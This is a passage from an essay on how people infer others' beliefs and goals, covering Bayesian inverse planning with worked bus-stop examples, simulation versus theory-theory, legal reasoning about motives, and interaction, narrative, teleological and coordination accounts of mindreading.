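Inverse planning uses Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. For a belief *b*, a goal *g* and an observed action *a*,

P(*b*, *g* | *a*) ∝ P(*a* | *b*, *g*) × P(*b*, *g*)

The left side is the probability that the person has this belief and goal, given what they did. On the right, P(*a* | *b*, *g*) is the probability that someone with this belief and goal would act that way, and P(*b*, *g*), the prior, is how probable the belief and goal were before the observer saw the action. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies the two terms on the right for each explanation they are considering, then divides each product by their sum so that the probabilities add up to 1.

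The probability of the action comes from a planner, which favours options with higher utility but allows for mistakes. Without that allowance, one careless step by Ana could rule out the true explanation for good. A common choice is the softmax rule:

P(*a* | *b*, *g*) = exp(β*U*(*a*)) / Σ exp(β*U*(*a*′))

Here *U*(*a*) is the utility the person expects from the action, given their belief and goal, and the sum covers all the actions open to them. The number β sets how reliably they choose the better option. If β is 0, they choose at random, and if it is large, they almost always choose the best. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) applies the same rule to agents who take many steps, replacing utility with the estimated cost of the best plan after each step.

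Suppose that walking to either street costs Ana 4 units of effort and that catching the last bus is worth 2 to her. She also has a friend in Mill Street who would drive her home, but she hates to ask, so a lift is worth only 1. Staying at the office is not an option. The utilities she expects are then:

| | Mill Street | Station Road |
|---|---|---|
| She has not heard about the move | 2 − 4 = −2 | 0 − 4 = −4 |
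| She has heard about the move | 1 − 4 = −3 | 2 − 4 = −2 |

With β set to 1, the probability that she goes to Mill Street is exp(−2) / (exp(−2) + exp(−4)) = 0.88 if she has not heard. If she has, it is exp(−3) / (exp(−3) + exp(−2)) = 0.27. An observer who had no idea whether she had heard should now think it 77% likely that she has not:

0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27) = 0.77

But perhaps the bus company put a leaflet through every door, and the observer thinks that only one person in five missed it. The prior is then 0.2, and the result is

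(0.2 × 0.88) / (0.2 × 0.88 + 0.8 × 0.27) = 0.45

It is now slightly more likely than not that Ana knows about the move and is on her way to her friend. The observer can treat further evidence in the same way, with 0.45 as the new prior that she has not heard. Suppose she stops at the old bus stop, which she would do with probability 0.8 if she had not heard and 0.1 if she were visiting her friend. The probability that she has not heard then rises to 0.87.

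The value of β matters as much as the prior. If β is 3, Ana will seldom choose the worse option, so her setting off for Mill Street is stronger evidence that she has not heard. The probability that she has not heard is then 0.95 with equal priors and 0.84 with a prior of 0.2. If β is 0, the observer learns nothing from her walk.

### How closely the method matches people's judgements

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed people animations of a figure moving through simple mazes and asked them what its goal was. Over three experiments, they compared the answers with versions of inverse planning in which the figure either kept one goal throughout, could switch goals on the way, or could have an intermediate aim, such as passing through a certain point. People's answers were close to those of an approximately rational observer. The version that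 best matched their answers depended on the animations, so people seem to be flexible about the sort of goal they look for.

A forerunner of this work, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe's *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, tested several models on judgements that people made both during a movement and when looking back. Looking back matters for explanation because later steps can change how an observer understands earlier ones. If Ana walks straight past the old bus stop, her turn towards Mill Street no longer looks like a mistake about the bus.

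Baker, Julian Jara-Ettinger, Saxe and Tenenbaum extended the method to beliefs in 2017. People watched a hungry student look for lunch on a campus where food trucks parked in two places, one of them hidden behind a building. In one case, the student walks past a Korean truck, looks behind the building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People tend to conclude that the student really wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck might be behind the building, although no Mexican truck ever appears. The model produces the same inference because few other combinations of belief and desire make the detour worthwhile. In two experiments, the model matched people's judgements well, and did so better than versions with parts removed or rules based only on how the student moved.

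According to *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, models of this kind closely match people's inferences about beliefs, preferences, rewards, costs, habits and intelligence. The paper extends these models to predicting emotions, which requires a more complex representation of the other person's mind. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) extends the method to how people interact in relationships.

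A close match is less impressive if researchers can adjust β, the costs and the priors until the model agrees with people. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) avoids this problem in a game where players look for the wizard who holds an amulet. The researchers fixed β at 0.5 in advance and gave the model the same costs that participants faced: 3 points to move, 5 to interact with a wizard and 1 to observe. They used these settings in all four experiments without fitting them to people's behaviour.

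In *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, Gweon, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues propose that even young children assume that people choose goals and actions by weighing rewards against costs. Each entry in the table of Ana's utilities is likewise a reward minus the cost of the walk. An observer who separates the two can learn more from an action than its goal. If Ana walks to the bus through a storm, she must badly want to catch it or hardly mind the rain. If she only has to cross the road to the stop on a fine evening, the observer learns almost nothing about how much she wants the bus, because even a weak desire would outweigh the cost. A model that infers both costs and rewards has matched people's judgements better than models that infer only goals.

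These experiments use small, artificial worlds in which a person could want or believe only a few things. The program for the amulet game could check every combination of goal and belief, but nobody has a complete list of what Ana might want or believe. Inverse planning therefore explains how people might weigh the explanations they have thought of, but not how they come to think of them. Heal's argument about relevance applies here too, because the observer has to pick out a friend in Mill Street from countless facts about Ana that are irrelevant to her walk.

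### A theory of planning, or the observer's own planner

Baker and colleagues describe their framework as an intuitive theory of how agents behave. On this reading, Ana's observer has a theory that people plan roughly rationally, and uses Bayes' rule to reason back from her action to her beliefs and goals. But Gordon points out that Baker and colleagues also acknowledge a simulation reading, on which people infer goals by "inverting one's own planning process". Both readings use the same formula. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) describes the framework in the simulationist way, as inverting the observer's own process for getting from beliefs and desires to actions.

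Gordon defends the simulation reading, which he calls first-person inverse planning. People already have a planning system, so they can run it on hypothetical beliefs and goals to see which would have produced the action. He repeats his earlier argument from simplicity, to which Stich and Nichols's reply still applies. He also suggests that the observer's planner could use mirroring. If seeing Ana walk activates the observer's own plans for walking, the planner receives evidence in a form it already uses.

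Gordon's third argument compares action understanding with vision. Some vision scientists describe seeing as computer graphics in reverse, because the visual system works out what scene would have produced the image on the eye. Gordon takes this to mean that the visual system inverts the physical process that forms an image. He concludes that observers should likewise invert the physical process of planning, not a theory of it. But the comparison seems to favour Baker and colleagues. Images are formed by a process outside the brain, so the visual system can only use a stored model of that process. Observers do have a planner of their own and could reuse it, but vision gives us no reason to think that they do.

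On Gordon's view, the observer does not label the default beliefs and desires as belonging to anyone, and needs to record only the exceptions. He compares this with video compression, which saves space by storing only what changes from one frame to the next. He thinks this is also why people usually explain actions by citing facts. They say that someone steps off the path because there is a puddle, and adding that she *believes* there is a puddle suggests that something is wrong. Likewise, an observer would say that a commuter is going to Station Road because the last bus leaves from there. But no fact about the buses explains Ana's walk, so the observer has to mention what she believes.

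This would save observers from weighing hypotheses about every passer-by. But the way people talk is weak evidence for it, because they may leave beliefs out to be brief. Anyone who hears that the bus leaves from Station Road can work out what the commuter believes.

Gordon accepts that some states do not normally carry over to other people. Someone in pain does not expect everyone else to behave as if they were in pain. He suggests that infants learn "export prohibitions" for pain, hunger and other bodily sensations. Van Boven and Loewenstein's study of thirst at the gym does not refute him, because he says only that such states do not *generally* carry over. But it is awkward for his account that some of the best evidence that people use their own responses to judge others comes from the kind of state he expects not to carry over.

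The mazes and food trucks cannot show which reading is right, because most people can find a short route through a simple maze, so a theory of rational planning and the observer's own planner will usually give the same answer. The two readings should make different predictions when people consistently plan badly. Suppose a colleague has offered Ana a lift, but she waits in the rain for the bus because she has a nonrefundable ticket. An observer who assumes she is roughly rational will look for another motive, such as a dislike of the colleague. An observer who uses their own planner, and who would also have stuck with the ticket, will not need another motive. So if Gordon is right, people should be less inclined to suspect hidden motives behind mistakes they would make themselves.

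Simulation theorists also have to explain where the probabilities come from. If an observer runs their own planner once on Ana's supposed beliefs, it produces a decision to go to Mill Street, not a probability of 0.88. The observer could get a probability by running the planner several times or by noticing how narrowly one option beat the other, but simulation theorists would need to say which. The planner doesn't supply the prior either. The estimate that one person in five has not heard about the move could come from general knowledge about leaflets, or from the observer's own habit of throwing them away unread.

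*What Are They Up To?* found that people's expectations interact with what they see when they work out someone's intention, and that the balance depends on the type of intention. It associates simulation with the evidence in the movement and theory with prior knowledge, which suggests a hybrid in which simulation supplies the probability of the action and theory supplies the prior. But the formula does not require this division. The observer could get the probability of the action from a theory of planning, and the prior by assuming that Ana knows whatever the observer knows.

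To explain an action, a program needs either a model of other agents or a way to reuse its own decision-making. The program in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) infers goals and beliefs from an explicit model of how an agent perceives and acts. The one in *Sensorimotor Coarticulation in the Execution and Recognition of Intentional Actions* recognises an action by simulating actions from its own repertoire. In *Think Twice*, Wilf, Lee and colleagues (2023) based their method on simulation theory. They prompt a language model to pick out the events in a story that a character knows about, then to answer using only those events. Cuzzolin reported in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (June 2026) that almost all existing approaches adopt either theory-theory or simulation theory. The few exceptions include virtual characters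 that follow rules about social norms but simulate each other's beliefs and goals.

### Working out motives in a criminal case

Detectives and jurors also reason from what happened to what someone wanted, usually without numbers. Bex, Bench-Capon and Atkinson, in *Did He Jump or Was He Pushed?*, set out a way to do this for legal evidence. They begin with a pattern for justifying a decision: in the current circumstances, we should perform an action because it will bring about new circumstances that achieve a goal and promote a value. Someone might diet, for example, to stop being overweight, for the sake of their health. To explain an event, an investigator reverses the pattern and looks for an action, earlier circumstances and a motivation that would together account for the present situation. Bex and colleagues call this abductive practical reasoning, since abduction is reasoning from an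 observation to its best explanation.

Their example takes place on a bridge with a narrow footpath, low safety barriers and a tramline. Ahab is running across it and Ishmael is standing still. As Ahab reaches him, Ishmael falls into the river. Ahab may be guilty of murder or manslaughter, or he may be innocent. The possible explanations require different priorities and different evidence:

| Explanation | What someone put before safety | Evidence that would support it |
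|---|---|---|
| Ahab pushed Ishmael for revenge | revenge | threats, or signs that Ishmael had ruined him |
| Ahab pushed Ishmael to get past | his own progress | a reason for great hurry, such as a threat of dismissal |
| Ahab pushed Ishmael to help him die | Ishmael's wish to die | signs that Ishmael was suicidal |
| Ishmael jumped to his death | his wish to die | despair, bankruptcy or terminal illness |
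| Ishmael jumped to let Ahab pass | Ahab's progress | hard to imagine |
| Ahab pushed Ishmael out of the way of a tram | nothing | a tram, or a reason for Ahab to think one was coming |

A motive can explain an action only if the person ranked it above their motives for not acting. Most people put safety first, and if Ahab and Ishmael did too, only the tram explains the fall. If there is no evidence of a tram, or of a reason to believe in one, the investigator has to conclude that either Ahab or Ishmael had unusual priorities, and look for evidence of why. Ahab may also have pushed Ishmael to clear his path without realising that Ishmael would go over the barrier, so investigators can't simply infer what Ahab wanted from what happened. Bex and colleagues therefore treat chance as a third participant, which determines whether a push sends Ishmael into the river or only to one side.

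Like inverse planning, the method relies on a view of what people normally want, but it expresses that view as a ranking instead of utilities. Bex and colleagues do not claim that jurors reason this way, and their method is neutral between theory and simulation. A juror could know from experience that people seldom risk a stranger's life to save a few seconds, or could imagine being late and find that they wouldn't do it.

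The longer version of *Did He Jump or Was He Pushed?* criticises an account by Douglas Walton and Burkhard Schafer, who reason from a motive to an act and then ask whether this is the best explanation. In one of their examples, someone threatens to report a car thief to the police, and the investigator concludes that the thief killed that person to silence them. The paper objects that the same reasoning would count against any father who needed money and would inherit it if his daughter died. Walton and Schafer themselves note that very few parents kill their children for money, so an investigator has to explain why this one would.

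The objection is right that a motive is not enough, but Bayes' rule shows that the rarity of the act is not decisive either. Walton and Schafer also discuss a case in which five nurses had the chance to steal a drug and only one had been addicted to it. Suppose that a nurse who had been addicted would steal the drug with probability 0.05, and that each of the others would do so with probability 0.001. If one of the five certainly took it, and the investigator has no other evidence, the probability that it was the nurse with the addiction is

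0.05 / (0.05 + 4 × 0.001) = 0.93

This nurse is very probably the thief, even though beforehand the nurse was unlikely to steal the drug. An investigator needs to compare how likely each explanation makes the event, and the best explanation may still make it unlikely.

Bayes' rule is less helpful when the true explanation is missing from the list. In a Sherlock Holmes story that Walton and Schafer cite, a bride disappears before her wedding reception, and no ordinary motive makes sense of it. Holmes looks for a missing fact and discovers that her previous husband, whom everyone thought dead, has come back. Someone who only applied the formula to the listed motives would still get an answer, because their probabilities always add up to 1. Suppose that Ana heads for neither stop and instead climbs over a churchyard wall, which she would do with probability 0.01 if she had not heard about the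 move and 0.002 if she had. With equal priors, the formula gives a probability of 0.83 that she has not heard, though her ignorance about the bus hardly explains the climb. The observer can't reject every explanation that makes an action unlikely, since that would have cleared the nurse. They have to ask whether some explanation they haven't considered would make the action much less surprising.

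## Accounts that give mindreading a smaller role

To explain why Ana is walking to Mill Street, an observer has to consider what she believes and wants. But a bus driver who sees her hold out an arm at a stop can pull over without considering either. Some philosophers and psychologists think that most interactions between people are like the driver's, and that theory-theorists and simulation theorists have therefore concentrated on something people seldom do. Others accept that people often mindread but think that neither theory explains how they do it.

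### Seeing what people are doing

The philosopher Shaun Gallagher defends interaction theory, the view that people understand each other mainly by perceiving and responding to one another. Gallagher (2008) argues in *Understanding Others* that theory-theorists and simulation theorists both assume that minds lie hidden behind behaviour, that people mostly understand each other by mindreading, and that the mindreader is an onlooker. The false-belief task fits the last assumption, because the child watches Sally and Anne without interacting with either. But even three-year-olds who answer wrongly are interacting with the experimenter, and they usually understand what the experimenter wants them to do.

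Gallagher thinks people can perceive most of what they need to know about each other. If someone standing by a locked door reaches for a set of keys, an observer can learn as much about the person's intention from the door and the keys as from guessing what is in their mind. A shopper recognises the cashier at once and can pay without considering what the cashier believes.

Gallagher traces these abilities to infancy, using two stages described by the psychologist Colwyn Trevarthen. Infants first respond to other people's faces, voices and movements. By five to seven months they can match the emotion in a face with the emotion in a voice. At about nine months they begin to attend to objects together with other people, and so learn what things are for. Eighteen-month-olds who see an adult try and fail to work a toy will pick it up and show the adult how. Gallagher holds that adults keep and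 refine these abilities.

Gallagher also appeals to experience, since people seldom notice themselves working out what others believe. This is weak evidence, because both theory-theorists and simulation theorists accept that mindreading can be unconscious. Bohl (2014), in *How do we understand others?*, adds that critics misrepresent mindreading theorists by saying they treat minds as hidden, because most of these theorists accept that people can perceive some mental states, or at least some signs that a creature has a mind. But Bohl thinks interaction theorists are right that nobody has shown mindreading to be common. Psychologists design their experiments to make people mindread, so the results cannot show how often people do it in daily life.

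A passer-by might see that Ana is in a hurry and even anxious, but nothing in her face or walk shows that she hasn't heard about the move. Gallagher accepts that behaviour is often ambiguous and that people sometimes puzzle each other. Interaction theory could therefore show that people need theory or simulation less often than philosophers have supposed, but it does not explain how anyone predicts Ana's decision.

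### Learning about reasons from stories

For the puzzling cases, Gallagher draws on Hutto's view that people learn from stories how to explain actions. Hutto, in *The Narrative Practice Hypothesis*, agrees that social roles and rules are enough for most encounters. He thinks people need to appeal to beliefs and desires mainly when someone seems to break a norm and others want to know why.

On Hutto's definition, a person who acts for a reason must have at least a belief and a desire that fit together. For example, someone may eat yoghurt because they want to be healthy and believe it will make them healthy. A child can know that a person likes yoghurt, or what a person believes, without understanding how a belief and a desire combine to produce an action. Hutto therefore denies that children who pass the false-belief task have mastered folk psychology. This argument works best against versions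 of the task that ask only what Maxi thinks, since a child who predicts where he will look must already connect a belief with a desire.

Hutto proposes that children learn how beliefs and desires combine by hearing many stories about people who act for reasons, with adults helping them follow along. A story about a woman who misses her bus because nobody told her the stop had moved would teach a child how a desire and a false belief can lead to an action. Stories also teach children to allow for a person's character and circumstances, an ability that Hutto thinks theory-theorists and simulation theorists hardly try to explain.

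One objection is that children could not follow such stories unless they already understood minds. Gallagher and Hutto (2008), in *Understanding others through primary interaction and narrative practice*, answer that the abilities infants develop through interaction are enough for them to begin following the stories. Hutto also assumes that these children already have a practical grasp of belief and desire, and explains its origin elsewhere.

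A theory-theorist can accept much of Hutto's hypothesis. Children who have learned from stories how beliefs and desires lead to action have acquired information about minds, and Stich and Nichols would call that information a theory. Hutto regards what the children learn as a skill, but he would need to show that the skill doesn't depend on stored information. Otherwise his hypothesis competes with the claims that folk psychology is innate or that children work it out like scientists, but not with theory-theory in its wide sense.

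Hutto also points out that the best way to learn why someone acted is usually to ask them. Eyal and colleagues' experiments support this, since people became more accurate when they could question the other person. Hutto thinks guesses are least likely to be right when people most need them, because the actions that call for explanation are those that don't fit the usual pattern. An observer could ask Ana why she is at the old stop, but people often have to predict a decision before they can ask about it.

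### Reasons in the situation

Roessler and Perner (2015), in *Pro-social cognition*, distinguish three ways of explaining why Max takes an umbrella. We can say that he takes it to stay dry, that he takes it because he wants to stay dry and believes it will help, or that he takes it because getting wet is unpleasant and an umbrella is a good way to prevent it. The third explanation mentions no mental states, only facts that count in favour of taking an umbrella.

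Perner, Priewasser and Roessler (2018), in *The practical other*, argue that people ordinarily understand actions in the third way, which they call teleology. On their account, young children are "pure" teleologists, who consider only the facts. A pure teleologist would reason about Ana like this:

1. It would be good for Ana to get home.
2. The last bus would take her home, and it leaves from Station Road.
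3. So Ana has a good reason to go to Station Road.
4. People do what they have good reason to do, if they are able to.
5. So Ana will go to Station Road.

Three-year-olds make this mistake about Maxi. Perner and colleagues think that older children and adults avoid it by also keeping a record of what each person has been in a position to see or hear. The bus company's announcement never reached Ana, so the predictor's record for her doesn't include the move. Using that record as a supposition, the predictor reasons that if the last bus still left from Mill Street, Ana would have a good reason to go there, and so expects her to go.

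The predictor has supposed something they know to be false, reasoned about buses, and attributed the result to Ana. They have not applied a law about what people with certain beliefs and desires do, imagined being Ana, or identified a pretend decision by introspection. Perner and colleagues acknowledge some affinity with simulation, and the procedure is very close to Heal's co-cognition. It differs mainly in requiring the predictor to judge what would be *good* for Ana. Neither procedure settles whether she will take the bus or a taxi, because she has good reasons for both.

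Perner and colleagues support their account with a game in which three children throw dice to win beads and try to be the first to fill a stack. Players may take beads from a common supply or from each other. Taking a rival's beads makes sense only to someone who sees that the players have opposed goals. A pure teleologist can't see this, because filling the rival's stack and emptying it cannot both be desirable. Children who passed a false-belief task took rivals' beads two and a half times as often as those who failed. This is some evidence against the view that children understand differing desires well before false beliefs. But the children who passed may have taken more beads because they were better at games or more willing to annoy each other.

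A second line of evidence concerns counterfactual reasoning, or reasoning about what would have happened if things had been different. In one story, a mother puts sweets on either a high shelf or a low one. Her tall son sometimes takes them to his room. Her small daughter sometimes takes them to hers, but can't reach the high shelf. One day the sweets are on the high shelf and the son takes them. Children are then asked where the sweets would be if the daughter had come instead. The correct answer is the high shelf, but most seven- and eight-year-olds say the daughter's room. Most children do not get this right until they are about 14.

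Brian Leahy, Eva Rafetseder and Perner added a false belief to the story by having the son stoop, so that his mother mistakes him for his sister. Asked where the mother thinks the sweets are, children again tended to say the daughter's room. Perner and colleagues argue that children who simulated the mother would get this right, because she saw no one tall enough to reach the shelf. But a child might simulate her badly, changing the belief about who came while keeping their own knowledge that the sweets left the shelf. Simulation theorists already expect people to sometimes fail to quarantine their own knowledge in this way. The result shows that children still find some false beliefs difficult long after the age of four, but it does not rule out simulation.

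Adults' explanations only partly support teleology. Bertram Malle and colleagues collected more than 6,000 explanations of behaviour from over 700 people. When people explained someone else's action, they gave that person's reasons about 60% of the time, and they more often stated the reason as a plain fact than as a belief or desire. For instance, they would say that Jane called her husband because she was late for dinner. Critics reply that the speaker takes Jane's belief for granted, since it would be odd to add that she didn't believe she was late. Perner and colleagues agree that a fact can't be someone's reason unless they are aware of it. The two sides still disagree about whether the speaker thinks of Jane's awareness as a belief.

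### Habits, roles, stereotypes and traits

The other 40% or so of those explanations cited factors such as personality and upbringing, as when someone says that John didn't vote because he is lazy. Pluralists such as Kristin Andrews and Shannon Spaulding would expect this, since they hold that people understand each other in many ways, including through habits, social roles, stereotypes and character traits.

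Borg (2018), in *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding*, illustrates the idea with Jill, who is in running clothes, red in the face and filling a glass at the tap. An observer might infer that she is thirsty and wants a drink, and so predict that she will drink. Or the observer might expect her to drink simply because people in that situation usually do.

Borg doubts that people could rely on such regularities without also attributing mental states. A learner who sees a hungry person leave some food untouched could take this as evidence against the rule that hungry people eat, or as evidence for the rule that people don't eat food they dislike. To decide, the learner has to consider whether the person likes the food. People also need to know which rule applies. If Karthik is sweating at the tap but last night saw a programme recommending sugared water after exercise, an observer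 who knows this will expect him to take the glass to the sugar before drinking.

Borg also argues that rules about behaviour are not simpler than rules about minds. Without the concept of wanting an apple, an observer would need a separate rule for each way of reaching for one.

These arguments show that rules about behaviour can't do everything, but most pluralists already accept this. Borg accepts that a tennis player may predict a serve from tiny bodily cues, though only by assuming that the opponent intends to play tennis. A learner can also acquire a rough rule, such as "commuters go to their usual stop", by ignoring the exceptions.

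Someone who predicts Ana's route entirely from her habits is not mindreading. Traits and stereotypes are harder to classify. Someone who expects Jill to answer a question in class because she is brave has not attributed a particular belief or desire to her, but they are using stored information about what brave people are like, which is close to theory-theory in its wide sense. Pluralism therefore mainly challenges the claim that simulation is people's default method. It does not settle how people predict a decision when habits and stereotypes are not enough to go on.

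Spaulding also argues that relying too much on generic information biases people's judgements of one another. Andrews notes that someone who takes gender stereotypes seriously may keep expecting a woman to fit them even after often seeing her act differently. Evidence that people use stereotypes therefore does not show that stereotypes work well for them.

### Becoming predictable

Roles and habits are useful for prediction only if people keep to them. In 2013, the philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki proposed that people become predictable by shaping one another, a process he calls mindshaping. On his view, as described in *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination* (Apperly, Devine and Butterfill, 2026), social experience makes people's minds easier for others to interpret, entitles people to expect certain things of each other, and makes them answerable to the same expectations. If Ana tells a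 colleague she will be on the last bus, the colleague can reasonably expect her to be on it, and Ana has a reason to keep her word or explain herself.

Mindshaping explains why predictions so often come true, but not how the colleague makes one. The colleague still has to work out from Ana's promise which stop she will go to, and no norm settles what someone will do if an announcement never reached her. Both theory-theorists and simulation theorists can use Zawidzki's idea. People who have shaped each other to think alike should be easier to simulate, and the norms they share are information they can use to predict each other. If Zawidzki is right, simulation may work well partly because people have made each other similar, not only because they have similar brains.

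### Two systems for tracking beliefs

Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, begin with conflicting evidence about adults. Some experiments, such as the one with the smurf, suggest that people keep track of others' beliefs automatically. In other experiments, people were slower to answer an unexpected question about someone's belief than a matched question about reality, and even remembering another person's belief took some attention. Butterfill and Apperly suggest that adults have one system that is automatic but limited and another that is flexible but demanding.

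They explain the limited system with an analogy. Sinéad has never heard of toxins but avoids food that smells foul. Smell lets her keep track of toxicity, without thinking about it, well enough to avoid many dangerous foods. In the same way, a person could keep track of beliefs, within limits, by representing something simpler. The simple system might record only a relation between Ana, the last bus and the place where she last encountered it, and expect her to return there. That would give the right answer about Mill Street without attributing a belief to her. The system could not handle her belief that a taxi would be cheaper if she shared it with a colleague.

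Butterfill and Apperly think this could also explain how infants and chimpanzees deal with some false beliefs before, or without, having the concept of belief. But some of the infant results are now in doubt, and some of the evidence from adults has another explanation. Borg reports that when Cecilia Heyes repeated the disc-counting experiment with an arrow instead of the computer-drawn figure, she found the same delay. The figure may therefore have slowed people down by drawing their attention to one side of the room, whether or not they considered what it could see.

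Borg also objects to dividing mindreading into fast and slow kinds. Listeners usually understand what a speaker means at once, and on one influential view of language this requires working out the speaker's intentions. If that view is right, people can attribute full-blown mental states quickly.

If the simple system exists, it replaces simulation in the cases it covers, since it doesn't use the predictor's own decision-making. It may still count as applying a very small theory. People would need the flexible system for everything else, and that system could use theory, simulation or both.

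### Mindreading as learned coordination

Apperly and colleagues now admit that the two-systems account did not fully explain how people attribute beliefs, and they think no other account does either. Most adults agree about what Maxi thinks, even though the evidence is never enough to determine what someone believes. Maxi might know that his mother prefers to keep food in the other cupboard, or believe that his chocolate is in its old place every day except Thursdays. People are also inconsistent, so a mindreader has to decide which of their choices to treat as mistakes.

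Apperly and colleagues propose that people learn to agree about what a person might be thinking. Speakers in a conversation tend to adopt each other's words and phrasing, and over years, similar influences give the members of a group similar ideas about other people's thoughts. A mindreader first rules out impossible thoughts, such as Anna Karenina having an opinion about smartphones. A few plausible thoughts then come to mind, and the mindreader chooses the one that other people, including the target, would find most appropriate. Apperly and colleagues call this asynchronous coordination, because people can do it alone using what they learned with others.

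This at least addresses how an observer thinks of possible explanations, a problem that inverse planning leaves unsolved. But "what comes to mind after years of dealing with people" identifies the source of the ideas without explaining how the mind selects the relevant ones.

The proposal is meant to explain why some people are better mindreaders than others. In a meta-analysis of 76 studies that followed children over time, earlier and later mindreading scores correlated at *r* = 0.40, about as strongly as general intelligence scores do in early childhood. Early mindreading still predicted later mindreading in studies that controlled for language and executive function, which includes self-control and working memory. Most older children and adults have the basic concepts of belief and desire, so Apperly and colleagues argue that having these concepts cannot explain the lasting differences.

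Their most interesting evidence comes from a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues, including Apperly and Devine. The researchers helped young adults from varied backgrounds write stories based on their own experience, and let them decide which interpretations were correct. The 2,612 adolescents and adults who answered questions about the stories did better when they resembled the author. This resemblance affected the best mindreaders least.

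As with the double empathy problem, both simulation theory and theory-theory can explain why resemblance helps. Simulation theory less obviously explains why resemblance should matter least to the best mindreaders, unless they are also good at adjusting their pretend inputs. Theory-theorists can say that people who share the concept of belief still differ in how much they know about other kinds of people. This reply fits a finding, cited by Apperly and colleagues, that people with a more accurate idea of how personality traits go together do better on advanced mindreading tests. Researchers also need better measures to choose between these explanations. A review of 273 studies of adults, which used 75 different measures, found that mindreading tests often did not correlate with one another.

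The most radical part of the proposal by Apperly and colleagues is that a good mindreader attributes the mental states that a group would agree on after enough discussion. This standard is plausible when there may be no single right answer. In one study, 60% of a group of 20 young adults thought that a man pictured with his daughter was focused on what she was saying. In another group of 20, who read that he was about to tell her he was divorcing her mother, 80% thought he was worried about breaking the news. In a further study, older adults more often saw him as angry.

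Agreement is a worse standard for predicting decisions. People who have read the bus company's leaflet might all agree that Ana will go to Station Road and all be wrong. Apperly and colleagues allow that the best assumptions depend on the mindreader's purpose, and that assumptions suited to prediction may not suit assigning blame. They also accept that simulation can be useful when a problem is narrow enough. Their proposal is therefore best understood as an account of how people come up with plausible mental states and choose among them. It leaves room for theory or simulation in predicting a decision from those states.

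Researchers could test the proposal's prediction that a child who can apply one concept, such as false belief, in many situations will later do better socially than a child who has acquired more concepts but applies them less flexibly. If the prediction is correct, psychologists who want to know why some people understand others well should study how people use the concept of belief as closely as they have studied when children acquire it.
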